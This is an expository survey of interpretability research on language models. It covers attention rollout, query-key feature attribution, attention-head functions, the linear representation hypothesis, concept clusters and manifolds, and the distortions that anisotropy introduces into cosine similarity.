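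Words with little meaning of their own can carry a lot of information about the text before them. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to reconstruct the text before a token from that token's activations alone. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, articles and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions and nouns the worst. A head that attends heavily to a comma may therefore be using information about the whole preceding sentence.

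It is less clear how much models depend on such tokens. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words from the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. Deleting only the articles lowered it to 41.5%, and barely changed accuracy on a test with long texts (38.8% before, 38.9% after). Deleting words also makes a text ungrammatical and can change its meaning, so the larger drop is weak evidence about where a model stores context. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports interventions on punctuation tokens inside three models. In several layers of GPT-2, these tokens were necessary and sufficient to preserve the model's performance. This was much less true of DeepSeek and not true of Gemma, so researchers have to work out what attention to a comma means for each model.

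### Attention rollout and attention flow

An early remedy was to trace attention back through the layers to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both begin by averaging the attention weights in a layer over all its heads, to get a table A. They then mix A with the identity matrix I, which represents the existing activation that each layer carries forward:

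Ā = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these tables, R = Āₗ ⋯ Ā₂Ā₁ for a model with l layers, to estimate how much each input token contributes to each position in the last layer. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow between an input token and a position.

Suppose a position in the second layer can reach the input token "key" by two separate routes, one with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 and the other with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. Flow takes the smaller weight on each route and adds the two, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

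Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance by occlusion, with a marker for an unknown word in its place, and compared this ranking with the attention from the position that the final classifier uses. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were as follows:

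| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw weights do well in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, and badly from the second layer on, as expected if mixing is the problem. But anyone studying this model could have used the first layer's raw weights and done about as well as with either new method. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, none of the three measures correlated above 0.14 with the gradient.

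Rollout also becomes less informative with depth. For example, in a text of two tokens, the first position might keep 0.8 of its own content and take 0.2 from the second after the averaging with I, while the second keeps 0.9 and takes 0.1 from the first. If every layer has these weights, after 12 layers rollout attributes 34% of the first position and 33% of the second to the first token, so the two positions are almost indistinguishable. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua observed this convergence in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements (*Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, 2026). They point out that rollout ignores the value vectors, the normalization steps and the feed-forward layers, and they don't regard it as a causal or faithful explanation.

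Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. They also warn that in models that predict the next token, where positions can attend only to earlier ones, both attention rollout and attention flow will be biased towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) reports that attention flow takes too much computation for large language models and that rollout does not take the model's output into account. On a question-answering dataset, the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output, reached an average precision of 73.7 in picking out the relevant words, compared with 23.1 for an adapted version of rollout.

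### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Rollout and flow estimate which tokens an activation draws on, but not which information at a position made a head attend there. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) look for that information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one interpretable property, such as "yellow" or "title before a name".

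The dot product of query and key that gives a head's attention score can be written as x_qᵀWx_k, where x_q is the activation at the position the head is updating, x_k is the activation at the position it may attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If x_q is approximately Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and x_k is approximately Σⱼ bⱼfⱼ, where the f's are features and the a's and b's are their strengths, then

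score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀWfⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown query-key attribution. Suppose "yellow" has a strength of 2 at one position, "banana" has a strength of 3 at another, and the head's matrix gives 0.5 for the pair. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the weight on the banana position relative to any other position by e³, or about 20. In a head whose matrix gives −0.5, the same pair divides that relative weight by about 20.

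In a second calculation, Kamath and colleagues estimate what the attention was used for. They calculate how much each head contributed to each link between a feature at one position and a feature at another position in the next layer. A head's contribution depends on its value and output matrices as well as its attention weight.

### How a model checks that a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

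Kamath and colleagues traced each answer backwards. "Yes" depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" on a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the position of "banana", and the specific inputs did not explain why the answers differed. But the information came through what they call concordance heads in the yellow prompt and discordance heads in the red prompt.

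Query-key attribution measures how the colour word, on the query side, and "banana", on the key side, jointly affect the attention score. In concordance heads, "yellow" and "banana" raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In discordance heads the signs are reversed. A concordance head that attends to "banana" turns generic information from that position into a signal that the statement is plausible, and a discordance head turns it into a signal that something is wrong. The answer depends on which kind of head attends, so a heatmap averaged over heads could show the colour word attending to "banana" in both prompts even though the answers are opposite.

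To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed only the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when the changes to the features were moderate. Amplifying the output of just one of these heads also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one sign of discord is enough to reject it.

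The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At the position of "23", a feature for numbers that are five apart matches the "5" in the first sum and conflicts with the "6" in the second. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model calculated the sum before judging it. Such a calculation could still have gone undetected, because the sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. The intervention is better evidence, because changing the colour information that the heads received had the predicted effect on both their attention and the answer. It shows that the heads can decide the question about colour, but we don't know how many other kinds of statement they check.

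The method also worked on other prompts. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, certain heads attended to the correct option because of a "correct answer" feature there. The model's answer changed when the researchers suppressed this feature at the correct option and added it to a wrong one. When they asked in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small") and weakened the "opposite" features on the query side, the model offered near-synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in a model trained to use fewer attention connections. In that model, five combinations of key and query account for 80% of the influence of "large" features on the answer "small".

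### Limits of query-key attribution

The attribution explains a score, but the weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the others. If "banana" has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 5, "banana" gets 12% of the attention. Kamath and colleagues regard this competition as a limitation of their method. They can calculate the attributions for every position, but they still have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to account for competition by applying the softmax to features, which gives the share of attention that one feature would give to each of the others. However, each feature then competes with the whole dictionary instead of only the features present in a real text.

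Errors in the sparse autoencoder also prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had computed the "correct answer" feature. The basic formula leaves out information about word order that many models add when they compute queries and keys. Because the links between features pass through feed-forward layers, an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

Another method gives similar results without a sparse autoencoder. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare how queries and keys vary together when a chosen property matches and when it doesn't. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys carry that property. In one task, a model reads that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z and so on, and must say where the jam is. A head could attend to "Z" because that box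 goes with the word "jam", or because the jam was second in the list. The researchers found separate directions for the two reasons in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Swapping the information in either set of directions moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. Some of each attention score remained unexplained, and the researchers had to decide in advance which properties to look for.

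### When high attention marks a mismatch

A large attention weight between two words doesn't always mean that the model associates them, though many readers assume it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool that shows what a head does across a large sample of ordinary text, not only on the prompts for which researchers first noticed it. The tool displays attention patterns, query-key attributions and the information a head passes on. One middle-layer head in Haiku seemed to link places with people and other places, but the pairs were odd. For example, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets.

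Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in the same country, although one city is foreign. For example, a sentence might list Oslo with four Spanish cities and say all five are in Spain. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the Oslo example, this extra weight shows that the model can tell Norway from Spain, but someone who saw only the heatmap might conclude that the model had confused them.

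The geometry of the head's queries and keys explains the pattern. In the model's activations, a country and its own cities are mildly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform these activations, and the averages over countries and over cities are subtracted, the similarity falls to −0.47. For a country and foreign cities, it is 0.01. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities and does little to raise the scores of foreign ones. The softmax then redistributes the attention among the remaining tokens. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

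The pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Query-key attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The Zambian feature was there because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at the position of "a".

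When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. This is good evidence that the match between countries matters, but the match doesn't fully explain the 0.87. With the other 51 African countries, which don't match Zambia either, the median was only 0.27, so something about Ivory Coast or its name must have added to the effect.

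Anyone can now view attention patterns for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, using displays announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). But the attention pattern alone would not have solved the "Ivory" case. Splitting an attention weight into pairs of features with Anthropic's *headvis* code requires a trained dictionary of features, which many models lack.

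A head can also attend to a token because of one feature and copy different information from it. Another head in Haiku, which works like an induction head, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. Its query and key match on the "ee" sound, but it copies the line break, which helps the model predict that the line will end.

### Heads with several functions

Anthropic's researchers had earlier studied a head in one of Haiku's first layers that attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps calculate the width of a line of text. Using HeadVis, Luger and colleagues found that the head does two other tasks. Haiku's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends from later to earlier pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form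 separate clusters for the three tasks, which the researchers treated as a first hint that the tasks were distinct.

Identifying a head's function is also easier than describing it exactly. The attention patterns and attributions suggested that the head would join the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

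The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, however, was most active in texts that contained no such questions. It seems to help the model identify which earlier item it is about to mention, for example in a dialogue or a classification task. Quite different features are active in these cases, but the head's key matrix brings several kinds of "relevant content" feature close together. Luger and colleagues think answering questions is probably a special case of one general function. They aren't certain, partly because they can't state the function precisely enough to test it on every example.

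In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a function can also be spread over several heads. They split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. One head looks like a standard previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and it also attends to punctuation and line breaks. Other heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens too, largely because of one part of the query weights that the heads share. Removing that part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing other parts of the query weights had no distinguishable effect.

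*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after the task. Ablating retrieval heads, for example, shows that a model needs them to find a hidden sentence, but not that they do nothing else or that a large weight from one of them means the same thing in a different kind of text. Kamath and colleagues caution that their own labels describe only what a head did on the prompt they were studying. If a head mattered for questions about honesty, it would be premature to call it an honesty head before examining it on ordinary text.

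### Obstacles to a full account of attention

Luger and colleagues list four obstacles to breaking attention down into units that each do one thing. The first is that researchers have studied too few heads to know what such units look like. They don't know, for instance, how often a head uses competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". The second is that one head can have several unrelated functions, as the line-width head does. Later parts of the model can still separate these functions, because a head can write the output of each one in a different direction.

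The third obstacle is that several heads may perform a function only in combination, so that none of them makes sense alone. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement attention layer whose features could each draw on several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active to reach the same accuracy, though they describe these results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues found probably wouldn't qualify, because it is also visible in individual heads.

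The fourth obstacle is that researchers might find the right units and still have no simple way to describe them. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is fairly easy to label because it is a single direction, but the answer-selection head matches many queries with many keys and may have no simpler description than the full list of those matches. Luger and colleagues would like someone to start with an easier case, by replacing the line-width head with three heads that each perform one of its tasks and checking that together they reproduce the original's output.

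## The case that clusters show a model's concepts

Attention heads match and copy information already in the activations, so explaining how a model handles a concept such as honesty also requires explaining how activations represent it. Researchers look for the answer in clusters and directions. How models learn and how their layers use activations both give good reason to expect this geometry to carry meaning.

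### Why similar activations might share a meaning

To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation h with a vector u for each possible token, then converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax. For any two tokens s and t, this gives

log (P(s) / P(t)) = h · (uₛ − uₜ)

If two contexts, with final activations h₁ and h₂, lead to exactly the same probabilities, then (h₁ − h₂) · (uₛ − uₜ) = 0 for every pair of tokens s and t. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the differences uₛ − uₜ normally span the whole space, and h₁ must equal h₂. Training therefore favours similar final activations for contexts that call for similar continuations, such as "She paid the cheque in at the" and "He took out a loan from the".

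In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), Zhao, Behnia and colleagues predict a stronger effect. In their analysis, as training continues, the set of tokens that can follow a context matters increasingly more than how often each one does. Contexts with the same set then collapse together within part of the space. They confirmed this on synthetic data and small samples of real language. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that word embeddings trained in this way form semantic clusters.

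Similar continuations don't guarantee similar meanings, though. Much the same words can follow "the soup is too hot" and "the soup is too cold". The derivation also covers only the last layer. For earlier layers, the argument is that attention heads and feed-forward parts begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, which means taking many dot products. If a concept lies along one direction, a later component can read it with a single dot product.

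### The linear representation hypothesis

This idea is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 definition: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." As a formula, an activation is

h = b + Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction for concept i, xᵢ is the strength of that concept in the text, and b is a constant vector. Only a few concepts are active at once. A model can then have many more concepts than dimensions, provided that their directions are nearly at right angles, as *How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains. For example, suppose that b is zero, the directions have length 1, and a sentence has a strength of 5 for care and 2 for authority. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.05, reading off care gives 5 + 2 ×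 0.05 = 5.1, which is close enough.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, so known exceptions refute it, while the weak version covers only some concepts, so no exception can. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, concept and set of texts at a time. It then holds if some linear map Wh + b predicts the concept with an error below a stated limit. They show why the details matter with a small GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. The survey treats whether the model uses this information as a separate question that requires an intervention to test.

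Even "linear" has several meanings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a displacement, which is what the concept adds to an activation, from a readout, which is the direction a probe uses to detect it. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, but sentence length also affects the second number. The best probe direction may then be (1, 0), which leaves out the second number. Both directions are correct, one as the displacement and the other as the readout, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71.

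The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues regard this gap between theory and evidence as an open problem. They also describe a study in which Merullo and others found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and chief executives.

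### Directions, clusters and manifolds

A concept can have a direction without forming a cluster. For example, sentences about wrongdoing might have activations h = xw, where w is a unit vector and x is spread evenly from 0 for a white lie to 1 for a murder. The dot product with w recovers the seriousness of each act exactly, but no gap divides the sentences into groups. Conversely, three compact groups at 0, 1 and 2 on a line are obvious clusters, but no single linear threshold separates the middle group from the other two.

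A manifold is a curve or surface, and a concept's values can lie along it in a meaningful order. Days of the week are the standard example. If they lay on a straight line starting at Monday, Monday and Sunday would be furthest apart. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from both Sunday and Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, which fits the weekly cycle. The circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it.

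However, researchers record only separate points. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that sparse sampling makes an underlying shape look like a cloud of points. Seven clusters of weekday activations could be seven unrelated categories or seven places on a ring, and researchers can tell which only from how the clusters are arranged.

### From word senses to concepts found without labels

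Interest in this geometry began with older models that gave each word a single vector. In these models, the vectors for "king" and "queen" differed in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman". How well such patterns held depended heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues report that one set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on some tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

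BERT gives a word a different embedding in each context, which lets researchers compare the word's senses. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted six senses of "bank" and found that some formed clearly separate clusters in BERT but were hardly separated in Flair, an earlier model. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) measured how well BERT's activations distinguish senses. It averaged the activations for each sense in a training set, then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest average. This method reached an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for the earlier model ELMo. Because the test used new sentences, the clusters were not just an effect of the plot.

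These studies started with a dictionary's list of senses. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, wanted to find concepts that nobody had specified in advance. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They drew 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept about 210,000 word occurrences. They left out function words, words that appeared only once and words that appeared more than ten times.
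2. They recorded BERT's activation for each occurrence at every layer, averaging over the pieces if BERT had split the word.
3. At each layer, they applied hierarchical clustering with Ward's method, which always makes the merger that adds least to the total variance within clusters. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ members with centres μ₁ and μ₂, the variance added is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².
4. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial to avoid very large clusters and many tiny ones.
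5. Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, with the original sentences, and judged whether each was meaningful. They also judged whether neighbouring clusters made sense when combined.

The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. They considered joining 187 clusters to a neighbour, and 142 of these also made sense when joined. Some distinctions were finer than a linguist would normally draw. For instance, BERT had separate but neighbouring clusters for decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money. Another cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid" and "housekeeper", and included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not mention anyone's gender. A researcher with a fixed list of categories would probably have missed this association.

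This is stronger evidence of a model's concepts than a successful probe, because the clustering algorithm had no labels to learn from. But the standard for "meaningful" was generous, and a cluster could meet it if its words shared an ending or capital letters. When Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. They define a concept as a group of words that is meaningful to people, and conclude that BERT learns concepts outside standard linguistic categories. Their claim is only that these groups are present in BERT, since they didn't test whether its predictions depend on them.

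Later work has reduced the memory that clustering needs and tried to connect the clusters to models' predictions. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, train a small network to assign each activation to one of a fixed set of codes. Their method needed 2.5 GB of memory for 500,000 tokens, while hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000. When they removed the direction of the assigned concept, the confidence of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changed by 0.726 on a news-topic task, but Llama 2's changed by only 0.028. A concept that is easy to find may therefore affect one model's answer much more than another's.

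### Abstract and moral concepts

Concepts such as ambition are harder to study because no particular word marks them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built pairs of texts with the same structure, such as "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". They trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven models. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50% before the first layer, where the probe's only input was the embedding of the last token, and well above 50% in every later layer. Probes with fewer than 80 parameters still worked well, so it is less likely that they had learned the concepts themselves rather than detecting them in the models. The researchers conclude that the models infer these concepts, and describe a detected concept as what a model might be "thinking" about. Their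 evidence supports the claim that the concepts are present in the models, but a probe can't show that a model is thinking about them.

Reblitz-Richardson asked how several moral concepts relate to one another. The study paired 240 moral sentences, 40 for each of six kinds of moral concern, with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, which fits an arrangement Reblitz-Richardson calls integration, in which the directions are distinct but share a component. If the directions had nearly coincided, the model might detect only that a text has moral content, while directions at right angles would have suggested six unrelated categories.

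The six non-moral directions were almost at right angles when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. When all six shared one set, their average similarity rose to 0.53, because every probe also learned how that set differed from other text. The similarity of 0.26 for the moral concepts is much less likely to have this cause, because it came from the matched design.

The arrangement also appeared in a larger model and in one with a different architecture. During training, the average similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.34 within 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. As an outside check, Reblitz-Richardson calculated directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. These directions agreed weakly with the original ones for all six concerns, with similarities of 0.07 to 0.21.

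When Reblitz-Richardson applied clustering algorithms to the moral sentences without labels, however, the groups hardly matched the six concerns. Adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one, peaked at 0.032. Silhouette scores of 0.06 to 0.08 indicated that the sentences barely formed clusters. Clustering alone would have missed distinctions that the probes detected almost perfectly. The six directions also did not divide into concerns about individuals and concerns about groups, the split that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, but with only six directions the test had too little power to rule it out.

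The study also includes moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two conflicting concerns explained 11.8% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4.4% for pairs of concerns that were not involved. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The comparison supports the view that dilemmas share something with the concerns in them. But about 88% of the direction is unexplained, and the paper attributes much of that to writing style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the other examples are plain statements.

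Reblitz-Richardson concludes that language models develop structured moral representations, and describes integration as a precondition for moral reasoning. The paper states that probe directions show where information is readable, not whether the model uses it. It reports some interventions but treats them as preliminary because they were not compared with random directions.

### Operations in a chain of reasoning

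Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, come closer to the question of how a model reasons, because they study kinds of reasoning step instead of topics. They collected correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B wrote for mathematical and theorem-based problems. GPT-5 then labelled stretches of text with one of eight operations, including breaking down a problem, recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. In a sample of 81 stretches for which most human annotators agreed on a label, GPT-5 chose that label for 64.

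The researchers took one activation for each stretch, reduced it to 128 dimensions and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. If μ is the average for one operation in the training data and μ′ the average for all the others, the direction for that operation is

d = (μ − μ′) / ‖μ − μ′‖

The method scores a new stretch by applying the same projections to its activation and taking the dot product of the result with d. Because the method uses labels, it is more like a probe than like Dalvi and colleagues' search for unknown concepts. Plots of the results show clusters, but in a space built to separate them.

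The obvious objection is that deduction contains words such as "therefore", or that final answers come at the end. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained other classifiers on position alone and on word counts alone. The scores below are AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

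In Qwen2.5-7B, activations scored only 0.041 higher than word counts, but other controls were more favourable. The probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919 on stretches with vocabulary typical of a different operation. Among stretches from similar positions in a solution, scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.973. The result also held without discriminant analysis, with scores of 0.872 to 0.938 across the three models. In the middle layers, even the same token had different activations depending on the operation around it.

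These controls are good evidence that the activations contain more than word counts and position. They don't show that the activations contain anything beyond the text, since GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. A model might represent that a passage is a deduction, as a reader does, whether or not that information helps it carry out the deduction. Consistent with this, the probe scored 0.955 on steps with factual errors, only slightly below its 0.971 on comparable steps without errors.

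Jeong and colleagues also intervened on attention. When they stopped the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, that token's activation matched the step's operation less well. This is causal evidence about how the information forms, but not about how the model later uses it. They conclude that models maintain a "faithful representational correspondence" between their written reasoning and their internal geometry. If "faithful" means that the geometry reflects what produced the answer, it is a strong word for this evidence. Elsewhere they call their analysis primarily diagnostic and describe their labels as approximate categories of expressed reasoning, not of hidden mental states.

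### Concept manifolds

A method that looks only for directions can miss curved structures. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) searched for concepts without assuming that they are linear. They took 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences, used UMAP to reduce the activations at each layer to 50 dimensions, and applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of any shape. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave tokens unclustered.

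Across nine versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, the median share of tokens in a cluster was about 45%, falling from roughly 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The clusters' median separation was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they were real but not sharply divided. A language model labelled 46% of the concepts in Llama-3.1-8B as semantic and 45% as syntactic, compared with 40% and 53% in Qwen3-8B.

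One test of whether clusters reflect meaning compared English sentences with their Mandarin translations. In Qwen3-8B, a sentence and its translation shared 24.4% of their cluster membership on average, while mismatched sentences shared 20.1%. In GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, the figures were 14.1% and 14.0%. The small difference in Qwen suggests that some clusters capture content shared between languages, although punctuation and sentence structure may also contribute to it.

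Specht and colleagues conclude that non-linear concept manifolds exist and that their arrangement across layers is similar in several models. They do not claim that the models use these manifolds. Their method allows for curved shapes, but a dense region need not be curved, so the clusters are better evidence of grouping than of non-linearity.

Studies of individual manifolds provide clearer evidence of shape. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere that corresponds to their positions in the night sky. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work in which whole numbers lie on a helix that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Researchers replaced activations and found that the helix plays a part in addition and subtraction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters in a line lies on a curve,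 and attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line's width. These cases show how a concept is arranged as well as that it is present, and the last is part of an account of the steps the model takes. However, they concern quantities with an exact structure, which researchers can't specify as easily for honesty or fairness.

For the concepts of days and months, the geometry also matches the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted one curve to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and another to its output probabilities, and found that distances along the two curves nearly corresponded. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly when researchers move activations along such curves, for example in tasks about colour and temperature. There would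 be little reason to expect these results if clusters were only a by-product of plotting.

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays includes many points that researchers never observed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether the regions between the days are part of the model's representation. A model could represent intermediate colours and temperatures, but it is much less clear what a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean.

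## Whether clusters come from the model or from the analysis

To find a cluster or a direction, researchers choose a measure of similarity, a method of plotting or grouping, a set of texts and often a set of labels. Any of these choices can produce a clear cluster or direction when the model has no matching concept, and some can hide a concept the model does have. Most of these problems are fairly easy to check for.

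### A component shared by every activation

The simplest problem occurs when one coordinate is large in every activation vector. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and a length of √101 each, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. Without the shared 10, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. If the 10 is the same for every text in a study, it makes all the texts look alike even though it carries no information about any of them.

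*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this anisotropy and describe the activations as lying in a narrow cone. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for the same layer from the measured similarity.

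Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a handful of dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, another model of that period, a single dimension accounted for at least 99%. They call these rogue dimensions.

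A rogue dimension distorts cosine similarity more if it also varies between texts. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) differ only in the first entry, yet their cosine is −0.98. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only about 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the pairs of words that counted as similar were now largely different. The rogue dimensions responded mostly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions.

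Their remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This made cosine similarity agree better with human judgments of word similarity in all four models they tested, except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Subtracting the mean also makes the result depend on the sample. In the extreme case where the sample contains only (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), subtracting their average gives them a cosine of −1.

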